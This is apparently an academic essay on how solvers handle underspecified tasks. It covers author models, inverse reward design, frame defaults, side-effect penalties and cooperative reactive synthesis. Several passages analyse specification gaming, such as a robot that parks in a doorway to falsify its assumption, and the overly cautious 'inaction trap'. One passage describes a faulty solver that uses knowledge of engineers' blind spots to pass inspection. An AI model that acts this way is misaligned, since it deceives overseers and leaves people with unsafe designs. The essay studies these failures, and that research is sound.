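The speech act equations suggest one source for the difference. Suppose each author chooses between "in order" and a text that states exactly what she wants, and the literal listener regards the 286 ordered lists of up to three digits as equally likely. After "in order", that listener gives the wanted list a probability of 1/286. If all the texts cost the same and *α* = 1, both authors write "in order" with probability 1/287, and the solver learns nothing. Suppose instead that the full sorting condition is harder to write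 than the other texts, with an extra cost of 4.27 in the equation's units. The author who wants sorting then writes "in order" with probability 0.2, while the other can still write "return the empty list" at no extra cost. The probability of sorting rises to about 0.98, entirely because of how much effort authors put into writing.

Even so, the equations misdescribe the person who wrote the sorting task. The speaker in the equations knows how a literal listener would interpret her words and leaves details out to save effort, whereas the task's author forgot them. An accurate author model would have to include forgetting as well as effort.

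A solver needs only very coarse knowledge of authors to reject an absurd answer, but it can need much more exact knowledge to choose between two sensible ones. In the choice between sorting and an empty list, the probability of sorting would still be about 95% if the true likelihood were 0.02 instead of 0.2. The choice is harder when the solver is given [2, 1, 2] and has to decide whether the author wants [1, 2, 2] or, with duplicates removed, [1, 2]. Suppose that authors who want every number kept write only "in order" with probability 0.2, and those who want duplicates removed do so with probability 0.05. With equal priors, the first reading has a probability of 0.8. If the 0.2 should have been 0.02, that probability falls to about 0.29 and the solver should give the opposite answer.

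### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this kind of reasoning to reward functions, which score what a robot does. They compare the designer of a reward function to the speaker in the speech act equations. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function does not penalise it. A robot that follows the function literally may drive through lava.

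Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, on the assumption that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let *M* be that environment, *v* the reward function that Alice wrote and *w* a candidate for what she truly wants. Then

*P*(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* × *E*),

where *E* is the average score, judged by *w*, of a robot that pursues *v* in *M*. The number *β* expresses how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate *w*.

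Alice had only dirt, grass and targets in mind, so *M* contains no lava. Two candidates that differ only in how they score lava give every route in *M* the same score, and Alice was equally likely to write *v* under either. Her text is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose that a route through lava takes 4 steps and a detour takes 7, that each step subtracts one point, and that entering the lava subtracts either 0 or 4 points, with equal probability. A literal robot goes through the lava, because Alice's function scores that route −4 and the detour −7. A robot that maximises the average score also goes through the lava, since the averages are −6 and −7. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, since the lava route could score −8 and the detour scores −7. Hadfield-Menell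 and colleagues chose worst-case planning because averaging throws away the uncertainty that their method is meant to preserve.

They tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grids were 5% lava. They compared how often two robots entered lava: a cautious one that used the method and one that followed the stated reward literally. In the simplest version, the robots could recognise lava but had no instructions about it. In another, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to a second sensor that had always agreed with the first in training. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably in both. In harder versions, the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. The method worked about as well when Alice's reward depended directly on those numbers, but both robots did worse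 when her reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer Alice's wishes from routes planned on the classifier's labels, which have no simple linear relation to the 50 numbers.

The experimenters wrote Alice's reward functions or drew them at random, without involving real designers, so the results show what the method can do when its assumptions about designers hold. The method also needs the true reward to be among the candidates, and it assumes that designers' errors are simple and not systematically biased. Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid anything its designer didn't foresee, even if it is a pot of gold rather than lava.

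Later work relaxed parts of the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about designers but allows the true reward to lie outside the class of functions the designer can write. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several forms of caution, such as comparing each possible reward with that of a familiar baseline.

However, a wrong model of the author can lead to overconfident conclusions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study robots that learn what people want from demonstrations. A "literal" human simply does the task, while a "pedagogic" human picks actions that teach. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to walk on grass or pavement, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show this. Suppose a robot starts at even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees someone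 walk on the pavement. If it assumes the human is literal, it gives a probability of one third that grass is allowed. If it assumes the human is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong if the person just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Whenever the human and robot share the same payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof compares both pairings with a third, in which both partners are literal. The literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal pair, because the human teaches in order to improve on literal behaviour. The pedagogic robot with a literal human does no better than the literal pair, because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human.

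Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people. In one condition, participants were asked only to score points, and in the other they were also asked to teach a learner. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot because it makes more demanding assumptions. Giving that robot a model that better predicted people's behaviour did not solve the problem.

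This is evidence against elaborate author models, but not for having none. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still infers what the human wants by assuming that people mostly act on their goals, so it is not a literal solver in the sense of the dilemma. Its model of the person is simpler, which makes the robot harder to mislead.

### What an author model contains

Four kinds of information recur in these accounts.

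| Information | In the sorting example | In the formal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | People want their own numbers back far more often than they want an empty list | The prior probabilities |
| Context | The author supplied [3, 1, 2] and presumably had a reason | Grice's context; the environment *M* that Alice had in mind |
| Writing costs | The permutation condition takes more effort to write than "return the empty list" | The cost *C*(*u*) |
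| Typical omissions | Authors often forget to say that the output must reuse the input's numbers | Only roughly, through *α* and *β* |

The entries for sorting describe people who write sorting specifications, not a particular person, and a designer could fit them into a few lines. Inverse reward design also requires little knowledge. The robot needs to know which environment Alice had in mind and that she is a fairly competent designer, but not that people dislike lava. With this limited knowledge, it gives up opportunities that a robot with better knowledge of Alice would take.

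The formal accounts are weakest at explaining forgotten conditions, which cause the gaps that authors least expect. Effort explains why someone would deliberately write a short text, and *β* allows for designers who fall short of the best choice. Neither explains why engineers remember peak temperature but forget the wear from repeated heating. To fill that gap from knowledge of authors, a solver would need to know what engineers in the field tend to overlook.

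### From information to danger

The case against human-blind AI depends on two inferences: that a solver models people if it uses information about authors, and that it is dangerous if it models people.

The first claim is true if "models people" is understood broadly. The likelihood 0.2 helps a solver predict what authors leave out, so a solver that stores it has an author model, however small. Storing it as part of a fixed ranking of readings, worked out in advance by a pragmatic listener, would not obviously change that. But Kumar and Garrabrant were concerned with models that predict human judgement, such as whether engineers will approve a design. Knowing that people rarely ask for empty lists is almost no help in predicting such judgements. On their narrower understanding, a solver can use information about authors without having a human model.

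The second inference is the weakest step. It is plausible for a solver with a detailed picture of the people who check its work, but not for one that knows only the four facts about sorting. Kumar and Garrabrant express the loss of independent audits as mutual information between a system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, which can be large or small. Shah also counts bits, and his argument requires the number to be large. That is a reasonable assumption for a system meant to be as useful as possible in every field, but much less so for one that sorts lists or proves theorems.

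Knowledge of what engineers tend to omit is the hardest part to dismiss. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation includes systems that can infer which loopholes people will overlook, and engineers often forget to test the conditions they forget to write down. A working solver that knows engineers overlook repeated heating could add that condition to the hypersonic aircraft's specification, but a faulty solver that favours designs likely to pass inspection could use the same knowledge to save weight in places nobody will check.

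## Default rules that fill gaps without consulting an author model

Defenders of default rules would prefer that a solver not know what engineers tend to forget. They propose that it apply a rule fixed in advance, such as "leave alone whatever the text doesn't mention", to every specification. The rule is meant to exclude most of the answers that forgotten conditions would have excluded, without predicting which condition a particular author forgot.

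Two kinds of rule have a long technical history. Logicians and programmers developed rules that make a system change as little as possible. Researchers working on automatic methods for building controllers developed rules against sabotage, in which a controller spoils the conditions its task depends on. Rules that make a solver refuse or ask a question leave the gap for the author to fill instead.

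### Whatever the text does not mention stays the same

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action does without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, illustrates it with three people and a room. Alice is in the room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. From an axiom that anyone who enters the room is in it afterwards, we can conclude in classical logic that Bob is in the room, but not that Alice is still there or that Carol is still outside. More axioms could cover Alice and Carol, but a realistic description would need one for every action and every fact that the action doesn't affect.

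In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed a single rule to replace all these axioms. Under his frame default, a fact that held before an action still holds afterwards unless this contradicts something else that follows from the description. Let *R*₀(*x*) mean that *x* had property *R* before the action and *R*₁(*x*) that *x* has it afterwards. The rule is then:

from *R*₀(*x*), if it is consistent to assume *R*₁(*x*), conclude *R*₁(*x*).

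This keeps Alice in the room, and a matching rule for negative facts keeps Carol out. That second rule doesn't keep Bob out, because the axiom about entering implies that he is in.

The closed-world assumption fills in missing facts by treating a statement as false if the system cannot derive it, just as travellers assume that no train runs at 3 a.m. if the timetable lists none. The programming language Prolog has a similar rule called negation as failure, under which "not *p*" succeeds if the attempt to prove *p* fails. The closed-world assumption can conflict with the frame default. If a database puts Alice in the room at noon and has no entry for one o'clock, the closed-world assumption implies that she is no longer there at one, while the frame default implies that she is. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which default applies to each kind of statement.

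A preference for less change can also allow the wrong change. In the 1980s John McCarthy tried to solve the frame problem by accepting only accounts of events in which the set of abnormal changes could not be smaller. Researchers at Yale University found a counterexample in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Fred should die, but McCarthy's method also accepts an account in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and Fred survives. Apart from the loading, each account contains one change the other lacks, so neither set of changes is smaller.

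The Yale researchers argued that their example also counted against default rules like Reiter's, but Lifschitz points out that they did not use Reiter's frame default. Logic programs that use it can express the effects of actions as one-way rules. Such a rule lets the program infer Fred's death from a loaded gun, but not an empty gun from Fred's survival. Nothing in the description then unloads the gun, so it stays loaded under the frame default and Fred dies. Lifschitz says the frame default eventually became the basis for important applications.

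### Frame conditions for programs

The frame problem arises in programming when a procedure is specified by what must be true before and after it runs. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) brought the problem from logic to programming. Suppose a bank specifies a £50 transfer by requiring one account to fall by £50 and another to rise by £50. A procedure that also empties a third account meets the specification. The bank could add that all other balances stay the same, but it would also have to say this about names, addresses and interest rates.

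One remedy, which logicians call explanation closure, lists the only actions that can change each fact. For example, an account's balance changes only if a transfer names that account. Another remedy lists the only things each procedure may change. Program verifiers such as Dafny let authors write this list in a "modifies" clause and reject code that changes anything else. Applying the clause requires no information about the author's wishes beyond the list.

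For a procedure that sorts an array in place, the clause would name that array. The solver then can't change a second array, but it may still replace [3, 1, 2] with [1, 1, 2], because the frame condition allows any change to the array named in the clause. To prevent this, the solver also needs a rule about how much that array may change.

### Least change on the sorting task

Suppose the specification again requires only that the output be in ascending order, with equal neighbours allowed. The solver works with digits from 0 to 9, and a default rule makes it choose the accepted list that differs least from [3, 1, 2]. Which list it chooses depends on how the rule measures difference.

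| What the rule minimises | Answer | Change in that answer | Change in [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with a new value, at the same length | [0, 1, 2] or [1, 1, 2] | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of squared differences, at the same length | [2, 2, 2] | 2 | 6 |
| Numbers deleted, with the rest left in place | [1, 2] | 1 | Not possible |
| Swaps of two numbers, with no other change allowed | [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 |

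The first measure is the obvious one for a programmer who thinks of a list as a row of cells. Only the 3 is out of place, so replacing it with a 0 or a 1 fixes the order with a single change. The intended answer changes every position, which is the largest possible change by this measure. The second measure, standard in statistics, keeps the total movement small by averaging the 3 and the 1 to get two 2s. Only the last measure gives the intended answer, because it allows nothing except rearrangement.

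The table also shows that a rule can exclude most of the wrong lists and still fail. Of the 286 ordered lists of up to three digits, 285 are wrong. The first rule excludes all but two of the wrong lists, but it also excludes the right one, so the solver is certain to fail. The rule based on swaps succeeds because it supplies the condition the author forgot, that the output be a permutation of the input.

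The result in all four cases depends on how change is measured, so "change as little as possible" gives a solver little guidance until somebody chooses a measure. No single measure suits every task. If an author asks for the largest number in [3, 1, 2], a solver that may only rearrange the list can't answer. Whether designers can choose good measures without knowing what authors want is a separate question.

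### Penalties for side effects

Planners and learning agents can apply the same idea to their surroundings. Their designers subtract a penalty for side effects, so that the agent maximises

reward − *λ* × change,

where *change* is the distance between the resulting state of the world and a baseline, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline can be the state of the world at the start, or the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing. With the first baseline, a robot pays a penalty when a colleague opens a window, so it has a reason to close the window again.

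Kumar and Garrabrant include impact measures in the existing safety work that doesn't rely on modelling humans. Shah replied that such work seems to avoid human models only because its arguments are for safety, not usefulness. He described "other things equal, we prefer plans with low impact" as supplying only a few bits of information about what people want. It doesn't specify which large changes are good. He also worried that a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce an AI system that never does anything, because it would treat a weak preference as a complete instruction.

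For example, suppose a robot earns 8 points for delivering a parcel by a slow route and 10 by a fast one. Moving the parcel counts as one change, and the fast route causes a second by knocking over a vase. If each change loses the robot *λ* points, the slow route scores 8 − *λ*, the fast route 10 − 2*λ*, and standing still 0. When *λ* is between 2 and 8, the robot takes the slow route, so it delivers the parcel and spares the vase, as its designers hoped.

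The robot might also have an equally fast route that avoids the vase but on which it brushes against a switch and turns off the building's fire alarm. This counts as a change of 0.2 because only a small switch has moved, so the route scores 10 − 1.2*λ*. The slow route beats it only if *λ* is above 10, but standing still beats the slow route once *λ* is above 8, so no value of *λ* makes the robot deliver the parcel and leave the alarm on. A measure that counted turning off the alarm as a large change would solve the problem, but somebody would have to know that alarms matter more than other switches.

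Shah was more hopeful about agents that learn from the state of the world. An unbroken vase in a busy corridor, for example, is evidence that people take care to walk around it. This information about people is more useful than a general preference for low impact because it helps distinguish good changes from bad ones.

Experiments with other kinds of penalty have produced the inaction that Shah feared. *RLVP* (2026) describes a method that trains agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for breaking rules along the way. When the experimenters kept the penalty but removed the reward, success at the task fell to zero in every run. Nothing in that version of the training favoured finishing the task, so the agents learned to avoid penalties without doing anything useful, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". To reliably combine high success with almost no violations, the experimenters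 had to add information about what they wanted, and the only version that managed it also gave credit for complying with the rules and started from demonstrations of good behaviour.

In *RLNVR* (2025), the experimenters penalised a language model for echoing text, repeating itself and giving empty answers, among other things. The combined penalties outweighed the reward, and the model settled on echoing simple text as the safest course. Cutting the penalties by 60 to 75% restored the balance. The experimenters concluded that designers must set penalties in proportion to rewards. This is difficult for a default rule because the right value of *λ* depends on how much reward the task offers, and the rule has to be set before the task arrives.

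Both experiments penalised particular faults that the experimenters had named in advance, not side effects as such. A side-effect penalty must also deter harms that nobody has listed, so the balance is probably harder to strike.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The controller runs indefinitely alongside an environment, which is everything it doesn't control. Few controllers can do their job in every possible environment, so authors usually write one formula, *φ*, for the assumptions about the environment and another, *ψ*, for what the controller guarantees. The synthesis tool then looks for a controller that makes *φ* → *ψ* true on every run, meaning that if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold.

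Suppose a robot must deliver parcels to an office behind a doorway that people and other robots also use. The author writes:

*φ*: always, eventually, the doorway is clear.
*ψ*: always, eventually, the robot delivers a parcel.

"Always, eventually" means that the event keeps happening, however long the intervals. The robot can meet this specification without delivering anything by parking in the doorway forever. The doorway is then never clear again, so *φ* is false, and an implication with a false first part is true.

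Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare such a controller to a football coach who promises to win if none of his players gets injured, and then injures one himself. Standard synthesis aims only for correctness, which means that *φ* → *ψ* holds. Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should also keep trying to meet its guarantees when the assumptions fail, not give up when it can't force success, and allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

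A widely used class of specifications called GR(1) contains a partial remedy. It distinguishes safety conditions, which forbid some event, from liveness conditions, which require some event to keep happening. In GR(1), a controller must obey its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment obeys its safety assumptions. Suppose a controller must grant each request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming but that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. Under the plain implication, the controller can refuse every request, which makes the assumptions impossible to meet. GR(1) forbids this because the first refusal breaks a safety guarantee while the environment has broken no safety assumption. But if the controller only has to grant each request eventually, no single moment counts as a violation, so it can again refuse every request through the same loophole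 that lets the robot stay parked.

Authors can also test for the danger in advance by swapping the roles and checking whether the environment could meet the assumptions whatever the controller did. If it could, no controller can force the assumptions to fail. The doorway example fails this test because a parked robot can block the doorway for good. However, Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, and it would rule out many specifications for which a well-behaved controller exists.

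### Cooperation levels

In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) make cooperation a default. Under their central definition, a controller keeps *φ* possible if, at every point in every run, some continuation consistent with the controller's behaviour makes *φ* true. The parked robot fails this test because no continuation ever clears the doorway.

Combining this requirement with the usual ones produces a hierarchy of cooperation levels. Bloem and colleagues reduce 128 combinations to 15 that differ in meaning. Five of these matter most for a correct controller, and each suits a different delivery robot.

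| What the controller ensures | How a delivery robot might behave |
|---|---|
| *φ* → *ψ* | It parks in the doorway |
| *φ* → *ψ*, and *φ* stays possible | It waits to one side and delivers when the doorway clears |
| *ψ* | It delivers through a second entrance but leaves a trolley in the doorway |
| *ψ*, and *φ* stays possible | It delivers through the second entrance and leaves the doorway free |
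| *φ* and *ψ* | It clears the doorway itself and delivers |

The second level is enough to stop the robot from parking. At every point, the run has a possible continuation in which the doorway keeps clearing. Since *φ* → *ψ* holds on every run, the robot keeps delivering in that continuation.

The synthesis procedure finds the highest level that a controller can achieve for the given specification. It can also produce a controller that moves to a higher level during operation. If the controller has to take an action that might lead the environment to break an assumption, it can't guarantee at the start that *φ* will remain possible. Once that action is over and the environment hasn't broken the assumption, the controller can guarantee this from then on.

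In the worst case, the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2^*n* rises from about 4 billion at *n* = 5 to about 18 billion billion at *n* = 6. Standard synthesis from the same logic has the same worst case, so asking for cooperation doesn't add to it at this level of analysis.

The hierarchy doesn't rank every pair of levels. The robot that waits respects the assumption but may never deliver if people block the doorway, whereas the robot with the trolley always delivers but obstructs everyone else. Bloem and colleagues say that which level is preferable may depend on the application, so somebody has to choose between them before synthesis begins.

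### Leaving the environment room to act

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, apply a similar requirement to GR(1), where synthesis takes much less computation. Their example has a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze with three columns and two rows. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the task's author assumes the obstacle will keep visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the middle column. A well-behaved robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then crosses. When the researchers gave the task to slugs, an existing synthesis tool, it produced a robot that parks in the middle passage if the obstacle doesn't move at once. If the obstacle goes through first, the robot moves to one of the corners the obstacle has to revisit and stays there.

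Majumdar and colleagues call a controller non-conflicting if it always leaves the environment a way to meet its recurring goals. If *L*(*f*) is the set of infinite runs possible under a controller *f*, and *L*(*φ*) is the set of runs on which the assumptions hold, they require that

beginnings of *L*(*f*) = beginnings of (*L*(*f*) ∩ *L*(*φ*)).

A beginning is any finite first part of a run. The equation means that every beginning can continue in a way that meets the assumptions.

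An author can't add this requirement to the specification as another condition on runs, because it depends on which other continuations the controller would have allowed, and a single run doesn't show those. This limits the repair loop of literal solving, at least for authors who can only add such conditions. They can still repair particular cases. For the parcel robot, the author could instead assume that "always, eventually, the doorway is clear or the robot is standing in it". A robot parked in the doorway makes this assumption true, so it still has to deliver. But the author has to notice the problem first, whereas the default rule applies whether or not anyone notices.

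The standard GR(1) algorithm uses three nested loops, each of which enlarges or shrinks a set of positions until it stops changing, and the new algorithm adds a fourth. At its central step, the new algorithm keeps a position only if some next move leads to a desired set of positions and the robot can force the next position to lie either in that set or in a second permitted set. For *n* positions, *g* recurring goals of the robot and *a* of the environment, an implementation that handles whole sets of positions at once needs on the order of *n*² × *g* × *a* steps. The standard algorithm has the same growth rate, but a version of the new algorithm that handles positions one by one has a worse bound than the best standard method.

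The researchers ran both algorithms on larger mazes.

| Columns × rows | Standard: states in controller | Standard: time | Non-conflicting: states in controller | Non-conflicting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

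All the standard controllers in the table block the obstacle, and none of the others do. Controllers that block take less time to compute and need far fewer states, because a parked robot has nothing further to plan. When the researchers let the obstacle move two steps at a time and jump over the robot, blocking became impossible. The standard algorithm then produced controllers closer in size to those from the new algorithm, with 3,926 states against the new algorithm's 6,000 in the maze with 20 rows.

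This is good evidence that a fixed rule can close one kind of gap completely, since the guarantee is proved and the experiments agree with it. The rule contains no information about the maze task's author. But the gap is narrow. The rule requires only that the environment have some way to meet its goals, even an impractical one. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to its starting corner to recharge before continuing. The robot has no information about batteries, so it may block the way back while leaving the way forward open. The rule would also let the parcel robot stand in the doorway for an hour at a time, as long as it always left eventually.

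### Scoring the controllers that pass

Rules about assumptions don't help when a controller meets its guarantees in a foolish way. In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) consider an arbiter, a controller that grants clients access to a shared resource. The specification requires it to grant every request eventually and never to make two grants at once. An arbiter can satisfy this by offering access to each client in turn, even when nobody has asked. Whoever writes the specification could add conditions that forbid unnecessary grants, but these are easy to forget, hard to get right, and restrict the controller more than necessary. Bloem and colleagues instead score each run and look for the controller with the best long-run average in the worst case.

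They use a simpler arbiter to show how much depends on the score. This arbiter has one client and must grant each request at once or one step later. The first scoring scheme gives one point for every step without a grant. The second gives one point for every step without an unnecessary grant.

| Controller | Worst-case average, first scheme | Worst-case average, second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Grants at every step | 0 | 0 |
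| Grants each request at once | 0 | 1 |
| Waits one step where it can | 1/2 | 1 |

Both schemes are meant to reduce unnecessary grants. The first picks the controller that keeps the client waiting, because one late grant can answer two requests. The second rates the prompt and slow controllers equally. To prefer the prompt one, the author needs to add a score for speed, and the method allows several scores in order of priority.

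With an "eventually" guarantee, the first scheme has no best finite controller. One that grants access every *k* steps averages 1 − 1/*k*, so a longer wait always scores higher. A controller would need infinite memory to average 1, because it would have to keep lengthening the intervals between grants. Bloem and colleagues prove that finite controllers can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, but in this example coming closer means making the client wait longer. The difficulty here comes from the scoring rule. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) has since provided quicker ways to solve the underlying games.

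Scoring deliveries also doesn't rule out parking in the doorway, at least under worst-case scoring. In the worst case, somebody else blocks the doorway forever, so a robot that waits its turn averages zero deliveries, just like the parked one. The score can distinguish the two robots only if the worst case excludes environments where nobody could deliver anything.

### Making the best attempt

The goal of not giving up, which Bloem and colleagues set out in their 2014 survey, suggests another way to deal with the doorway. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does and in at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. If the goal is *φ* → *ψ*, parking is admissible because it always succeeds. If the author drops the assumption *φ* and makes *ψ* the whole goal, parking never succeeds, but going through whenever the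 doorway clears succeeds in many environments. Going through then dominates parking, so a rule that allows only admissible strategies excludes parking.

*Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) develops this approach for robots. Existing tools report failure when no strategy can guarantee the task against every environment. The paper defines "admissibly rational" strategies, which always exist, and gives a sound and complete algorithm for finding them. A robot following such a strategy still makes its best attempt when success isn't guaranteed. The tradeoff is that the robot may fail even when the assumptions hold, unless a strategy that guarantees success exists.

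Two other lines of work deal with the assumptions themselves. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) is part of research on computing assumptions automatically, so that authors don't have to write them. *INPROVF* (2025) addresses the reverse of the doorway case. When the environment breaks an assumption while the robot is running, it uses large language models to repair the controller. That repair doesn't suit a human-blind AI, because language models learn from human writing.

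### Default rules on other kinds of gap

The rules from synthesis are of little use on tasks without an environment, but least change can sometimes help with ambiguous words. To "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a solver can delete one number to get [1, 2, 3, 4] or two to get [1, 3, 4]. A solver that minimises deletions returns the first list, which is probably the more common meaning. It returns the same list to an author who wants only the numbers that never repeat, without indicating that the request was ambiguous.

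Ben Green's question about pairs with a composite sum is harder to settle with a default rule, because a mathematical statement has no earlier state to preserve. A designer could adopt a rule that ignores a finite number of small cases, which would have prevented the one-line refutation at *N* = 1. But the same rule would reject valid counterexamples to a conjecture about all whole numbers.

The hypersonic aircraft shows both the appeal and the drawbacks of conservative rules. The solver made every part as thin as the specification allowed because nobody had mentioned repeated heating. Suppose a default rule makes it start from an aircraft that has flown for years and change only what the new specification requires. Most parts keep a thickness that has withstood many kinds of wear, including kinds the engineers forgot to list. The new aircraft is heavier than necessary, which may be acceptable.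 But if the nearest aircraft with a long record is much slower, its parts have never gone through the heating that cracks the new one, so keeping their thickness doesn't ensure that the new parts will withstand it.

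## Refusing, hedging and asking when a specification has several readings

A rule that prefers the least change settles an ambiguity without alerting the author. Under other default rules, the solver first checks whether the specification allows different results. If it does, the solver refuses to answer, hedges by looking for an answer that suits every reading, or asks the author which reading is right.

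### Finding an input on which two readings differ

A task with a single input is underspecified if two different answers satisfy its specification, as [ ] and [1, 2, 3] do on the sorting task. When the answer is a program, the solver looks for two programs that satisfy the specification and an input on which their outputs differ, called a distinguishing input. For example, a program that sorts a list and keeps repeats and one that sorts it and drops them both return [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2]. For the distinguishing input [2, 1, 2], the first returns [1, 2, 2] and the second returns [1, 2].

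In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), Jha, Gulwani and colleagues built a method around such inputs. It assembles short, loop-free programs from a library of components. Samanta's *Constraint-based Search, Part II* gives the example of a program that marks the rightmost 0 in a binary number. It uses three components: one adds 1, one flips every bit, and one keeps the 1s that two numbers share. The solver must work out the order of the components and where each gets its inputs.

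The method also needs an oracle, which is anything that returns the right output for a given input. A person can be the oracle. When researchers want a readable version of deliberately obscure malware, they can run the malware and use it as the oracle.

1. Find a program that agrees with every input-output example so far. If there is none, report failure.
2. Look for a second program that agrees with the same examples but differs from the first on some input.
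3. If there is one, send that input to the oracle, add the oracle's output to the examples and go back to step 1.
4. If there is none, check the remaining program against whatever specification is available, then return it or report failure.

Jha and Seshia (2015) define the second step exactly in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. They treat a program as the set of its input-output pairs. Given a finite set of examples *X* and a program *c* that contains it (*X* ⊆ *c*), the question is whether another program *c*′ in the library also contains *X*. If so, the reply includes *c*′ and a pair that belongs to exactly one of the two programs.

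Suppose the specification again asks only for ascending order and the library allows four programs.

| Program | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Output for [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Return the empty list | [ ] | [ ] |
| Count from 1 up to the length of the input | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Sort and drop repeats | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] |
| Sort and keep repeats | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 2] |

The solver starts with no examples and picks the first program. The counting program gives a different output for [3, 1, 2], so the solver asks the author for the correct output. Her answer, [1, 2, 3], rules out the program that returns the empty list and leaves three others. The solver picks the counting program, finds that the sorting program gives a different output for [2, 1, 2], and asks again. Her answer, [1, 2, 2], leaves only the program she wanted.

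Every answer removes at least one program, because two programs that differ on an input can't both match the oracle. If the library is finite, the loop must therefore end, but it can end on a wrong program because the search detects ambiguity only among the programs it can build. If the library contained only the first two programs, the author's first answer would leave the counting program. The solver would then find no distinguishing input, and the final check would pass because the output is in ascending order.

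A search for distinguishing inputs can also report ambiguity that the author doesn't mind, because it only checks whether the text permits different results. For example, if the author is happy for two entries with the same key to come out in either order, the search can find many distinguishing inputs even though the specification has no gap.

### Refusing and hedging

A solver that refuses returns an input on which the readings differ and the competing outputs, but no answer. The specification's author sees that [2, 1, 2] could give [1, 2, 2] or [1, 2] and adds a condition. Literal solving has the same repair loop, but here the solver finds the problem before anyone relies on a wrong answer. The penalty default in contract law is comparable because it disadvantages a party who could have spoken but stayed silent.

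A solver that refused whenever it found two accepted answers would refuse most useful tasks, including those that leave a choice open on purpose. It therefore needs a list of the readings that matter, as does a solver that hedges. If *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ are the sets of answers accepted under the listed readings, a hedging solver returns a member of *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ.

Suppose the listed readings of a specification for the input [3, 1, 2] are "sorted", "sorted with the same length" and "sorted with the same elements". Among lists of up to three digits, 286 meet the first reading, 220 meet the second and only [1, 2, 3] meets the third. The solver returns [1, 2, 3] because it meets all three. A hedged answer like this one meets every listed reading, so it is correct if the intended reading is among them.

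Often no single answer satisfies every reading. If the input contains 1, 2 and 3, "the input's numbers in ascending order" requires [1, 2, 3], while "the input's numbers in descending order" requires [3, 2, 1]. Without the phrase "the input's numbers", some answers satisfy both readings but are useless. For example, [ ] and [2, 2, 2] are in both ascending and descending order if equal neighbours are allowed. Hedging therefore supplies a forgotten condition only if at least one of the listed readings already includes it.

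A program can hedge on some inputs and refuse on others. If asked to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3], it can return the list unchanged, because both readings of the phrase give the same result. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it can stop and report that the readings conflict. Ben Green's question about pairs with a composite sum leaves a solver fewer ways to hedge. The reading that covers every *N* is false because it fails at *N* = 1, so only a refutation that works for arbitrarily large *N* would answer both that reading and the one he meant. The cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* hedges in a weaker sense, since it picks the route with the best worst case even when no route is good under every candidate reward function.

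The quality of the list matters to all three rules, but they fail in different ways.

| Rule | If the list omits the intended reading | If the list includes an absurd reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The solver may see no conflict and answer wrongly | It refuses tasks it could have done |
| Hedge | The common answer may be wrong | There may be no common answer |
| Ask | The solver may settle on a wrong reading | The author may have to answer another question |

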